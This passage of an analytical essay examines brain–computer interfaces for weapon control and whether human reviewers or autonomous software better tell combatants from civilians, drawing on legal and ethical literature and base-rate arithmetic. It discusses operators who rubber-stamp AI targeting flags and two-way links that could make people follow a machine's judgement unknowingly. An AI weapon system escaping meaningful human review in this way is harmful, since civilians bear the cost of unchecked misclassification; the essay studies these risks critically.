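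Lin and colleagues cite a proposal by Catherine and George Annas that soldiers should take enhancements only voluntarily and on the advice of a doctor whom nobody can order to prescribe them. This is a good safeguard, but it would also have to protect a pilot who refuses, for example by letting her fly a shorter mission instead of grounding her.

### What governments expect

Official documents are more ambitious than the trials. In 2021 the British and German defence ministries published *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*. Enemark quotes its forecast that within 30 years, growing use of autonomous and unmanned systems "could significantly increase the combat effect" of an individual. According to the paper, this would depend on better interfaces between people and machines, and human augmentation is likely to play an important part. *Cyborg Dawn?*, a critical study by the British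 campaign group Drone Wars UK, objects to the common argument that others will develop the technology if Britain does not, and calls for strict regulation.

NATO published a summary of its first strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in April 2024. The strategy presents these technologies as an opportunity for the allies and a threat if adversaries misuse them, and it commits the allies to principles for using them responsibly. Neither the strategy, which sets out policy, nor the British and German paper, which is a forecast by military planners, is evidence that a particular drug or device improves decisions about whom to attack.

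The British and German forecast also concerns how much force one person can use, which is a different goal from controlling it well. If a better interface lets the pilot supervise ten drones instead of five, her combat effect could double while her time for each target halves, from 24 seconds to 12.

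## Can brain–computer interfaces keep operators in control?

A brain–computer interface could let the drone pilot order or stop a strike without moving her hands. For most targets this would save her less than a second, because she spends nearly all her time deciding. Some military writers expect direct links between brains and machines to save much more, enough for people to keep up with AI. But the designs that could save more time either fire before the operator has decided or send a machine's conclusions straight into her brain, where she may find them harder to question.

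### How the devices work

Nerve cells signal to each other with small electrical pulses, which electrodes on or inside the head can record. Software called a decoder is calibrated to detect patterns in these recordings. For example, the pilot might imagine pressing a button with her right hand dozens of times, resting in between, until the decoder can distinguish the imagined press from rest. When the decoder later detects the pattern for the imagined press, it issues the matching command.

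The decoder estimates which of a few trained commands the operator means, but it cannot read her other thoughts. Engineers have to choose the confidence threshold at which it acts. A higher threshold makes it less likely to act when she has ordered nothing, but more likely to miss her orders or wait longer for a clearer signal.

Decoders also go out of date. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a report for the American think tank RAND, Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) explain that users have to recalibrate regularly because electrodes shift relative to the nerve cells and the cells' firing patterns change. A decoder may also fail if the task changes. That is a worry for a weapon, because the pilot would probably calibrate her decoder while calm and rested and then use it while tired and frightened.

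A headset records brain activity through the skull, which weakens and blurs the signal. An implant picks up a much clearer signal, but the surgery can cause bleeding, infection or brain damage. In 2020, according to Binnendijk and colleagues, most implanted sensors lasted only two to five years. The company Synchron avoids open brain surgery by placing its device in a blood vessel.

With an active interface, the user produces the signal on purpose, as the pilot does when she imagines the button. A reactive interface uses the brain's automatic response to something the user sees. Both are one-way links if they only read signals, while a two-way link also sends information back by stimulating the brain. Anna Gielas, who wrote about military interfaces for the ICRC's blog in 2025, gives the example of an artificial arm that lets its user feel how hard it is gripping. Researchers have also used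 stimulation to give a person navigation information from a simulated aircraft. This is still very far from sending the pilot a video or a judgement about who is in it.

### Speed and accuracy so far

The best results come from implants in people with paralysis. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a man who imagined writing by hand produced 90 characters a minute, with about 94% accuracy before autocorrection. People of his age type about 115 characters a minute on a smartphone. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described an implant that let a man with motor neurone disease converse at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% accuracy. In 2025 Matthew Willsey and colleagues reported that a man had steered a virtual quadcopter around an obstacle course by trying to move his paralysed fingers. In a simpler exercise, he took about 1.6 seconds on average to move a set of virtual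 fingers to their targets.

Headsets do worse. In 2013, Karl LaFleur and colleagues had five volunteers fly a quadcopter through rings by imagining hand movements. The volunteers reached up to 90.5% of their targets, but the aircraft flew at about half walking pace. In 2025, Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta tried to reconstruct sentences from the brain activity of healthy volunteers typing them. With electrodes on the scalp, their software got 67% of the characters wrong. A scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields cut this to 32%, but it is far too big to fit in a helmet.

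These devices can transform life for someone who cannot move or speak, but none of these results shows a healthy person giving orders faster by thought than by hand. Bypassing the muscles could in principle save a little time, since the brain's movement areas become active about a tenth of a second before a finger moves. Gielas suggests that an interface could save milliseconds "or even seconds". Saving seconds is plausible only if the ordinary control is slow, for example if the pilot has to work through a menu. In that case, a well-placed button might do just as well.

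Military use is less advanced than medical use. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes military use as in its very early stages and mostly confined to laboratories in a few countries. According to the introduction to Gielas's article, countries such as the United States and China are already field-testing interfaces, but the article describes no test with a weapon. Medical trials are also still small. By early 2026, the American company Neuralink had given its implant to about twenty people.

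In *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*, Jolivet (2025) expects brain–computer interfaces to be essential for developing military drones that operate on land. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider control of uncrewed vehicles one of the most likely military uses of these interfaces.

### Keeping up with machines

The argument for brain–computer interfaces starts from a fear that AI will make war too fast for people. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021), in *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, argue that armed forces could use neurotechnology to exploit AI in weapons while keeping a person in the loop to apply legal and ethical judgement. They think this could close the responsibility gap, but only with a collaborative form of command and a framework of "cyborg ethics".

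Binnendijk and colleagues go further in one respect, writing that brain–computer interfaces may be the only way for people to stay effectively involved if AI really does push the pace of battle beyond human decision-making. Advocates could easily omit that condition when quoting the claim. The RAND report also leaves open whether an interface would let people make meaningful decisions at that pace, and the human-centred proposal depends on this.

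Part of RAND's evidence comes from a game it ran in July 2018, in which technical and military experts used an imaginary toolbox of working interfaces in two urban combat scenarios. They expected faster communication, a better shared picture of the battle and the ability to control several machines at once. They also said each tool's value would depend on its reliability in combat. The game was a sensible way to explore how soldiers might use such devices, but it could not show that the devices would work, because the players were told to assume they did.

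For the pilot near the town, it is easy to work out what a faster link would gain. Her drones nominate two and a half targets a minute, which already means 75 seconds of work. Suppose she spends 29 of the 30 seconds in each review studying the target and making up her mind, and one second entering her decision. If an interface cut that second to a tenth, she would have:

2.5 × 29.1 = 72.75 seconds of work a minute

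The operator would still fall behind. To keep up, she has to cut six seconds from each review and finish it in 24. Even an instant brain–computer link would save only one of those six seconds, so she would have to spend five seconds less on judgement.

A two-way link might shorten the 29 seconds by delivering information faster than she can read it, but she would still have to weigh that information. Favaro and Schwarz (2022), in *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, recall a Soviet early-warning system that reported incoming American missiles and labelled the alert highly reliable. Soviet doctrine called for full nuclear retaliation. The duty officer during the 1983 incident, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the alert was false. An earlier alert would have helped him only if he could have used the extra time to question it. Mantellassi and Madziwa cite Favaro and Schwarz's article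 when they warn that a smoother flow of data could speed up decisions, leaving less time for human thought and giving the algorithm more influence.

### Firing on purpose, or by reflex

Koecke's legal analysis compares two ways of firing a weapon through an implant. In both, a soldier remotely operates an unmanned ground vehicle with a machine gun and a 360-degree camera.

In Mode A, which uses an active interface, the soldier looks around through the camera, finds a target and decides whether it is lawful. To fire, he imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The computer recognises the signal and fires the gun. This saves little time, because he still has to make a conscious decision.

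Mode B uses a reactive interface and works in four steps:

1. The computer shows the soldier a rapid stream of pictures of the vehicle's surroundings, a new one every 200 to 500 milliseconds.
2. His task is to spot lawful targets in the stream.
3. When he sees one, his brain responds about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appears, before he is aware of having recognised anything.
4. The implant detects the response, and the gun fires.

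The operator can disconnect from the system at any time, but he cannot stop a particular shot, because the signal that triggers it comes before he knows about it.

Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists would dispute part of this description, because they have treated a brain wave in the same time range as a sign that a person *has* become aware of something. Even if they are right, being aware of a gunman is different from deciding to shoot him, and Mode B leaves no time for that decision.

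Koecke tests both modes under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires states to review whether new weapons and means of warfare are lawful. She finds Mode A lawful because its operator can hesitate, look again and weigh the likely harm to civilians, as with any other remote-controlled gun.

She uses an example from Noel Sharkey to show what goes wrong in Mode B. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near a group of soldiers, killing a wolf that took one of his goats. To the soldiers, he looks like an attacker. A soldier in Mode A might notice the wolf, but in Mode B the gun could fire as soon as the soldier's brain reacted to the rifle.

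Reactive systems also make mistakes in much simpler tasks. Koecke cites a 2017 experiment in which participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare people without them. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up. If those rates applied to unarmed people, a gun that scanned 100 unarmed villagers would fire at 5 to 12 of them. Carrying a gun does not by itself make someone a lawful target, as the farmers with rifles on the pilot's road show.

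A supporter of Mode B could propose testing each soldier beforehand. The soldier would react to pictures in a simulator, then review them slowly to see whether he agreed with his own reactions. If he nearly always did, his commander could predict that his reflexes would be lawful. Koecke rejects this because the duty to spare civilians continues throughout an operation, so an army cannot meet it with an earlier test. Attackers must take every feasible precaution, and letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious one.

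This argument would not work against every autonomous weapon, because a machine might one day tell fighters from civilians better than a person can, and its owner could then argue that using it is the better precaution. Koecke thinks Mode B has no such defence because it relies on the same soldier's perception and can at best equal his conscious judgement. She also applies Kwik's model of meaningful human control, which requires that the soldier be able to abort an attack. A trained soldier can understand the system and choose when to use it, but he cannot abort an attack. She concludes that Mode B is unlawful from the start.

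The legal scholar Gregor Noll takes a stricter view in *Weaponising neurotechnology* (2014). He argues that the law presupposes one human being who thinks in language, while weapons of this kind spread thinking across people and machines. He would require such a thorough review of each decision that the weapon would no longer save time. Koecke replies that soldiers under fire do not talk themselves through the law either. She is right, and her own objection depends only on whether the soldier can still change his mind, not on Noll's theory of language.

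She acknowledges that other lawyers might disagree about at what stage the law should apply. They could say that precautions concern particular attacks and should not be part of a review of the weapon itself. On that view, an army could develop and buy Mode B but would have to take constant care whenever using it.

### Does the need for speed justify Mode B?

The law requires only feasible precautions, and it allows military considerations to count in deciding what is feasible. An army could therefore argue that conscious decisions are not feasible against a faster enemy. Koecke has two replies.

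She points out that the pace of battle affects both sides. If Mode B is unlawful, the enemy is not allowed to use it either, so neither side suffers a relative disadvantage. This argument holds only if both armies obey the law. An army whose enemy uses Mode B anyway is at a disadvantage, but the enemy's violation does not release it from its duties towards civilians.

A bigger difficulty is that the ban would not slow down computers. Koecke accepts that both sides could still react as fast as computer-based decision-making allows. An army that gave up Mode B for legal reasons could therefore buy a fully autonomous gun with no human in the loop, if the gun could pass the same kind of review.

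Her other reply is that armies set the pace of battle through the weapons they choose, so an army that speeds up the fighting by using Mode B cannot cite that speed to justify using it. This is a strong answer to whichever side speeds up the fighting first, but it is less convincing against a defender who has to respond to a pace that someone else set.

But Mode B would be a strange choice for that defender. Automatic defences can already fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a soldier's brain to react. When the possible targets are people in a town, someone has to tell fighters from civilians, and Mode B removes the time for doing so. The best case for Mode B would be an emergency in which delay also kills civilians, such as a gunman firing into a crowd. Even then, saving half a second would have to justify the risk of shooting a police officer who had drawn a gun to stop the gunman.

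### A pilot with five drones in the air

Enemark considers a different kind of operator, a fighter pilot accompanied by armed drones known as "Loyal Wingmen". Under American plans, each crewed jet would have up to five drones. The pilot would give the drones general instructions, such as where to fly and what to look for, rather than steer them, and would step in when necessary. One such drone, the American Valkyrie, can reportedly carry two small bombs.

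He sees a humanitarian benefit in letting this pilot use a brain–computer interface. The brain reacts faster than the body, so she could cancel an attack sooner if the AI had mistaken an airliner for an enemy aircraft. Suppose a bus drives into the target area when she has three seconds left to divert a missile. She needs 2.6 seconds to notice the bus and decide, and half a second to press a control, which is a tenth of a second too long. An interface that transmitted her order in 0.2 seconds would save the people on the bus.

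In most attacks, though, she would either decide with time to spare or notice the bus much too late, so the interface would make no difference. Flying near the drones already gives her a larger advantage, because it avoids the delay of a satellite link, which can be a few seconds.

Enemark nevertheless concludes that armed forces should not use such interfaces, partly because they might compromise the pilot's judgement. He assumes a two-way link, through which the drones' AI sends data directly into her brain. With a screen, she can see that a label comes from the machine and look for evidence against it. If the same information reached her mind without passing through her senses, she might come to feel "at one" with the AI, and overriding it would then stop making sense to her. She would still be in the loop, but her moral judgement would no longer independently influence the weapon.

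Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, have a similar worry about a device that warns a soldier of threats he has not noticed. They compare its warning to a comrade shouting "enemy to your left", but the soldier knows who is shouting and may know that this comrade panics easily. If the device's warning feels like his own perception, he has less reason to doubt it. Lubell and Al-Khateeb also think it unrealistic to expect soldiers to question a system meant to make them react faster. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* compares the danger to autocorrect, which sometimes changes what a person meant to write before they notice.

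These are predictions about devices that do not exist. Today's brain stimulation mostly produces simple sensations, such as touch, that users learn to interpret. Experiments are needed to find out whether people could tell a machine's more complex messages from their own thoughts, and Lubell and Al-Khateeb call for more research on this, as well as for training. But people already follow wrong advice that they know comes from a computer, and they would probably not become more critical if they could no longer tell where it came from.

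Military writers often call a team of people and machines a centaur, with a human head in charge of a powerful animal body. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke suggest that a better comparison is the minotaur, which has a human body and the head of a beast. In a minotaur team, the machine decides and the person carries out its decisions. Enemark uses this comparison to argue that people connected to an AI may end up following it.

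A person can become a minotaur without a brain implant. Sparrow and Henschke predict minotaurs because they expect machines to surpass people at tactical decisions sooner than at physical work on the ground. The pilot who approves every red box within a few seconds is already close to being a minotaur. A two-way link could make her situation worse by hiding the machine's influence from her. A one-way link would leave it unchanged, since she would still get her information from the screen and would only approve the boxes faster.

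### Can a soldier with an implant surrender?

Koecke argues that a soldier who fires through an implant becomes part of a weapon system, because the gun cannot work as designed without his brain. Legally, he is then both a combatant and a means of warfare. He can still act freely and disconnect himself, so he is not merely a weapon and keeps his rights and duties as a combatant. Some scholars have suggested treating all soldiers as weapons, enhanced or not, but critics object that this would reduce people to instruments.

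The status of such soldiers becomes a practical problem when they are captured. Soldiers normally surrender by laying down their arms, but Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that they can't lay down an implant. A prisoner could raise his hands and silently call in a strike through his implant. That would be perfidy, the war crime of pretending to have protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A wounded soldier might do damage unintentionally if his implant kept sending headquarters what he saw and heard.

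Enemark fears that captors would kill a pilot with an implant or force her to have it removed. If they could not tell who had one, they might treat every captured pilot as a threat. He even suggests that a pilot whose implant the enemy cannot jam would not gain a prisoner's protection when captured.

This seems too hasty as a matter of law, because merely having a device in one's head is not a hostile act. But captors who fear an air strike may not wait to find out whether a prisoner is using the device, so prisoners could be in danger even if the law protects them.

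Lubell and Al-Khateeb propose that a surrendering soldier declare the implant and show that it no longer works as a weapon. The soldier would need an off switch, and the captors would need a way to check that the implant is not transmitting. Lubell and Al-Khateeb expect verification to be the hardest part, because no army will want to tell its enemy how its devices work.

Engineers could reduce the problem by putting the connection to the weapon in a helmet or another removable unit and leaving only a short-range transmitter in the head. Neuralink's implant already communicates by Bluetooth with a nearby device. Captors could then disarm the pilot by taking her helmet, although they would still have to believe that she had no other connection.

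Implants also create risks for soldiers who are not fighting. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe an army that uses an electromagnetic pulse or malicious code to disable hundreds of enemy implants at once. An attack that caused brain damage might break the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. It could also injure medics and wounded soldiers, whom it is illegal to attack. A prisoner with an implant might need treatment that the captors' doctors could not give without knowing how the device worked.

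### Headsets and one-way links

Several of these objections apply only to certain designs. Surrender is a problem mainly for implants, because captors can take off a headset. The fear that the operator will mistake the machine's input for her own thoughts applies to two-way links. A headset that only reads brain signals avoids both problems, but it is the least accurate kind of interface.

| Objection | One-way headset | One-way implant | Two-way link |
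|---|---|---|---|
| Captors cannot disarm a prisoner | No, they can remove it | Yes, unless a removable part makes the connection | Yes, if it is an implant |
| The operator may not recognise the machine's input | Only as much as with an ordinary screen | Only as much as with an ordinary screen | Yes |
| The decoder may misread an order | Yes, most often | Yes, less often | Yes, depending on the sensors |
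| The weapon may fire before a conscious decision | Yes, if reactive | Yes, if reactive | Yes, if reactive |
| An enemy may interfere with the signals | Yes, if connected to a network | Yes, if connected to a network | Yes, and may also send false information to the brain |

Koecke describes both of her modes as using an implant, but her objection to Mode B applies equally to a headset, because it concerns whether a conscious decision comes before the shot.

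Misreading is also a problem for Mode A, which Gielas finds lawful. The interface might misread a pilot who imagines pressing the button while still considering whether to press it. She notes that a decoder adds uncertainty about what a person intended, so after an accidental killing it may be hard to tell an order from a malfunction. Requiring a second signal as confirmation would reduce such errors but use up some of the time the interface saved. For firing, an ordinary trigger is safer than the interface with or without confirmation, because people rarely pull a trigger by accident.

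The risks are very different if the interface can only stop an attack. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a measurable response within a fraction of a second. According to Binnendijk and colleagues, researchers have used this kind of signal, recorded from the scalp, to correct robots. A headset could pause a strike when it detected the response and resume only if the pilot confirmed by hand. This would be a reactive interface like Mode B, but a false signal would delay an attack instead of starting one.

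Such a brake would let some enemies escape during false alarms, and commanders might switch it off if that happened often. Policy on brain–computer interfaces would also have to permit the brake. Chatham House's *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019) calls for fail-safe features, which a brake could provide. Gielas suggests that states could prohibit interfaces from controlling weapons directly, and such a rule would need an exception for a device that can only stop a weapon.

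The brake would also work only if the pilot noticed that something was wrong. If the software misclassified the farmer's hoe as a rifle and she made the same mistake, her brain would produce no error signal, and the strike would go ahead.

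## Which approach would better tell combatants from civilians?

Software can already recognise tanks, uniforms and rifles, and it may soon do so more reliably than a tired soldier. But a person's legal protection often depends on what he is doing and whether he can still fight, and there seems to be no published test in which software matched a careful operator at judging this. The case for replacing the operator with built-in ethics is therefore strongest at sea and in the air, where most targets are objects, and weakest in towns. Keeping an operator helps in towns only if she judges each target independently of the software.

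### Recognising a rifle and judging the man who holds it

Software recognises an object by matching sensor data to a known type of thing. A person's status as a combatant or civilian is a legal condition, and it can change while the person looks the same. In Noel Sharkey's example, a man shoots a wolf near a platoon. Software might correctly detect the man, his rifle and the shot, and still wrongly treat him as an attacker. An observer could discover the mistake by spotting the wolf, checking where the barrel pointed, or knowing that local herders shoot wolves.

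Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law mostly decides such cases by visible signs. He is replying to critics of autonomous weapons, who often say that these cases require an attacker to understand intentions, which machines cannot do. An attacker may shoot an enemy in uniform who has no wish to fight, but must spare one who lays down his weapon and raises his hands, even if the attacker suspects a trick. The First Additional Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and the ICRC's commentary lists the usual signals, such as showing a white flag or, for a ship, lowering its flag. Software that detects these signals does not need to know what the soldier is thinking.

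The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising one means recognising an intention. A machine would also have to tell a real surrender from a fake. Heller answers that people are bad at spotting fakes too. If they were good at it, soldiers would have stopped faking surrender long ago, because it exposes them to fire.

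Heller's argument works well for a soldier who gives a standard signal in plain view, but he accepts that direct participation in hostilities is harder to identify. Under the ICRC's guidance, whether an act counts depends on its objective purpose and generally not on the person's state of mind. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the rifleman was thinking, but still has to work out what the shot was for. The wolf is the decisive evidence, and software that examines only the man and his rifle will miss it because it can't make sense of the whole scene.

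Heller also discusses an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look like toys, a machine might recognise them at least as well as the soldier. If they look real and the mother doesn't shout anything that explains the game, Heller grants that a person is better able to see that the children are playing. But he adds that the person may be a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die.

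*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) favours a rule for wars without uniforms under which a weapon would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence of direct participation, such as someone aiming a gun at soldiers. This would protect a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals. It would also miss a lookout with a mobile phone, which the article treats as an acceptable result of caution. According to the article, the rule would rarely lead to attacks on protected people. Such an attack could still happen if the farmer aimed at a wolf that had run between him and a platoon. The weapon would also need to stop treating people as targets once they were no longer participating, because a villager who fired on a patrol ten minutes ago and has gone home may have regained his protection.

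### Why a 95% accurate classifier can be wrong about most people it flags

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software scans 1,000 people in and around the pilot's town. Twenty are fighters and 980 are civilians, and the software is right about 95% of the people in each group. It flags 19 of the fighters and, by mistake, 49 of the civilians. The share of flagged people who are fighters is:

19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 28%

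The software makes the same proportion of mistakes with combatants and civilians, but there are 49 times as many civilians, so nearly three out of four people it flags as combatants are civilians. The law requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and flags that are wrong this often leave a great deal of doubt.

Now suppose that a person reviews every flag. How much she helps depends on how she does it:

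| Who reviews the flags | Fighters approved, on average | Civilians approved, on average | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Someone who is right 95% of the time, independently of the software | 18.1 | 2.5 | 88% |
| The same person, if she repeats half of the software's errors about civilians | 18.1 | 24.5 | 42% |
| Someone who approves 90% of flags whatever they show | 17.1 | 44.1 | 28% |

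The reviewer in the last row rejects one flag in ten, so her record would make her appear to be using her judgement. She stops about five attacks on civilians, but only because she stops a tenth of all attacks, and discarding every tenth flag would have the same result.

A reviewer makes the remaining flags more trustworthy only if she treats fighters and civilians differently. Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a fighter by:

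share of fighters approved ÷ share of civilians approved

For the independent reviewer, this ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19, which raises the odds from 19:49 to 361:49, a probability of 88%. For the reviewer who approves 90% of everything, it is 90 ÷ 90 = 1, so the odds stay the same. A military could measure each operator's ratio by testing them in a simulator on recorded cases with known answers. Counting how often an operator says no would not reveal it.

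By this calculation, two programs with independent errors would do as well as a program and a person, and so would a single program that was right about 99.7% of civilians. But programs that learned from similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes. A person may know things that no picture contains, for example that it is market day or that the local police wear brown. She loses much of this advantage if she has only the same blurred image and a label that biases how she reads it.

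People also neglect how common a feature is when they use it to identify a target. Heller borrows a scenario from RAND in which a commander has credible intelligence that three enemy officials are travelling in a white Jeep with a black roof. He sends a drone to destroy such a Jeep without checking how many cars in the area fit the description. Most of them do, and the Jeep is carrying civilians. According to the legal scholar Peter Margulies, whom Heller cites, the American military made a similar mistake before attacking the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. It took the hospital's arches as confirmation that the building was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region.

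### What the tests have measured

Heller argues that machines are catching up, citing a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, and a security scanner that recognises certain guns with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic, who replied to him in 2025, traced both figures to company material. The scanner figure came from a promotional video, and the scanner's makers designed it to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

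Even if the 95% held on a battlefield, it would only match the software in the invented town, which is wrong about most of the people it flags. The figure also measures how well guns are detected, and many civilians carry guns. Schwarz and Renic add that computer vision has particular trouble recognizing human actions, because people perform the same action in different ways, different actions can look alike, and there are too few recordings of violence to learn from. Some of this will have improved since they wrote, but better recognition of actions would still not show why a man fired.

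The figures for people come mostly from experiments, many of them old:

- In a 2010 study that Heller describes, American military cadets saw brief glimpses of men holding guns or ordinary objects. They were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun if they had just seen the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress.
- In a 2012 study, police officers in a state of high anxiety made almost twice as many wrong decisions about whether to shoot. They shot about one in five suspects who were surrendering.
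- In a 2001 study of Norwegian cadets who had gone almost without sleep, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom they could not positively identify as combatants.

These results are alarming, but Heller doesn't report how machines perform on the same tasks. More recent evidence doesn't answer the question either, because the West Point cadets whom Kahn and her colleagues tested in 2025 had to identify aircraft, not tell combatants from civilians.

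Data from real wars are even thinner. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors, and that secrecy makes them hard to collect. The mistaken American strikes that Crootof lists have death tolls, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of the strikes that hit the right target. Israeli officers alleged that Lavender was wrong about 10% or so of the people it identified. That figure can't be compared with a 5% error rate among all civilians, which in the invented town means that 72% of flagged people are civilians.

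A useful trial would test soldiers, remote operators, software and mixed teams on the same scenes, including some with people who are surrendering, wounded or armed for their own protection. The testers would report errors separately for fighters and civilians, along with the number of each. Until someone publishes such a trial, claims that either approach is better at judging people's status are forecasts.

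### Would machines comply better than people?

Heller forecasts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. He bases this as much on human failings as on expected improvements in machines. In one experiment he cites, students who held a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns than students who held a ball. He also doubts that training can do much to reduce such biases. A study for Canada's defence department found that warning people about their biases had no consistent effect and that holding them accountable only partly helped. A study for the US Army concluded that soldiers in combat may not have time for techniques such as considering the opposite of what they are about to decide. In a simulation of ship air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

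This is a serious problem for any version of the human-centred proposal that relies on training. However, the only remedy Heller considers proven is slow, deliberate thinking, which a remote operator can do if her commander gives her time. Much of his evidence is about people who were frightened, exhausted or angry, but the drone pilot near the town is in no danger herself. Like a machine, she can wait to see whether a man raises his rifle, and she risks only a drone unless soldiers on the ground depend on her.

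Bo objects to comparing people with machines because most militaries combine the two, and it is increasingly hard to say which of them caused a mistake. Engineers and analysts build assumptions into the software, such as the idea that someone who regularly changes his phone number may be a combatant. The software then shapes what operators believe. Schwarz and Renic cite an American targeting system that let a person approve as many as 80 targets an hour, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" At that rate each target gets 45 seconds, which may be enough to identify a tank but is unlikely to be enough to judge whether a man with a rifle is a combatant.

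Heller agrees that people supervise weapons badly, so he would not have them do it. He would replace meaningful human control with what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the fighting starts, when they are rested and have time to think, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and confirm that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could.

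Certification suits a mission against tanks but is much less suitable for the man beside the pickup truck, because nobody can certify in the morning that he will still be fighting when a drone finds him in the afternoon. Decisions made calmly and in advance can also be wrong if they rely on information like the outdated file on the school in Minab, and a weapon will repeat a wrong assumption in every attack.

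In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that his critics' objections about data and testing also apply to human soldiers. No army can prepare a soldier for every situation or expose him to a realistic fear of death in training. A machine's training can cover far more situations and doesn't need to be frightening. Engineers have also reduced bias in some civilian AI, which Heller thinks is easier than reducing it in people.

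He also accepts autonomous weapons only in situations where they comply at least as well as soldiers would, and he says the state that wants to use them must prove this. He expects machines to meet that test fairly soon in the air and at sea. For close fighting in dense cities, he thinks it may take decades, and he adds "perhaps never". He and his critics therefore disagree much less about urban fighting than the tone of their exchange suggests.

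Bo and Heller still disagree about what the law demands. Bo says that distinction requires judgements about context as well as recognition. Heller objects that she never shows why, and that her one example, software mistaking a pickup for a tank, is a failure of recognition. Heller's argument is stronger, but the wolf would have been a better example. Schwarz and Renic also object that a machine does not understand what it means to kill someone, an objection that greater accuracy would not answer. Heller asks what moral case remains against a weapon that kills fewer civilians.

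### How reliable does a weapon have to be?

Hardly anyone in this debate demands that combatants be told from civilians perfectly. Even *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, which campaigns for limits on these weapons, accepts that the law cannot require perfection of machines when people are incapable of it, or require commanders to avoid all risk of a mistake. It predicts that the dispute will be about how much risk is acceptable.

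Bo asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50% or 70%, and notes that states have not agreed on an answer. These percentages mean little unless we know what they are percentages of. Suppose the military moves its software from the invented town to trenches with 980 fighters and 20 civilians. The software will flag 931 fighters and one civilian, so nearly every flag will be right. But each civilian's risk of being wrongly flagged is still 5%, the same as in the town. A sensible standard would have to limit both the share of attacks that hit civilians and the risk to each civilian present.

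*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon has no single reliability score because its reliability depends on the task, the place and the user. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, and less often if the soldier knows how to keep the sand out. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest source of radio waves in its search area. If someone fires it where civilians also transmit, it may "predictably misbehave" by hitting a civilian transmitter, even though it is working as designed.

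*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* extends this point with a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there, and the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can use a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or a small autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five cleaners and secretaries. The article argues that the attacker must choose the drone, because it would kill fewer civilians than a bomb that the law would allow.

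One objection is that the drone singles out the cleaners, whereas the bomb kills them only because they are near a target. The article replies that the drone is not an agent and makes no choices. The commander attacks the command centre in both cases, and a bomb cannot tell people apart at all.

If the bomb is the only alternative, the argument is persuasive. But an attacker who can fly an armed drone into the building might be able to keep a link to it, and a person watching the video could recognise a mop. The duty to take feasible precautions would then favour the drone with a human reviewer. The argument also doesn't apply to the road outside the pilot's town. No military objective there would justify a bomb, so being more selective than a bomb is not a reason to use the drone.

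Heller's standard of "at least as well as human soldiers" has the same difficulty. It is easy to meet if the soldier is an exhausted recruit under fire, but much harder if she is a rested pilot with ten minutes of video and authority to wait. Since the law requires feasible precautions, the fair comparison is with the best arrangement the military could use. Each enhancement that improves operators' judgement would therefore raise the standard an autonomous weapon has to meet.

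### At sea, at the front and in a town

On the open sea and in the air above it, most targets are ships, aircraft and missiles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that an attacker could not reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship, and that military aircraft fly much faster than airliners and carry electronic identification. The technocratic proposal is best suited to this setting because Arkin's ethical governor, which applies its rules to whatever the recognition software reports, would have reasonably accurate information.

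Civilians can still be present in combat at sea. In 1988, an American ship destroyed an Iranian airliner flying over the Persian Gulf. A person can help more by checking a different source, such as flight schedules or a radio call to the aircraft's crew, than by reviewing the same radar track again.

At the front, most of the people in sight may be soldiers in uniform. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports on a Ukrainian test two years earlier, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. In *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, Wilkins quotes the source, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". Weapons used like this do not distinguish between people, so the only judgement about who was in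 the area was made by whoever chose it.

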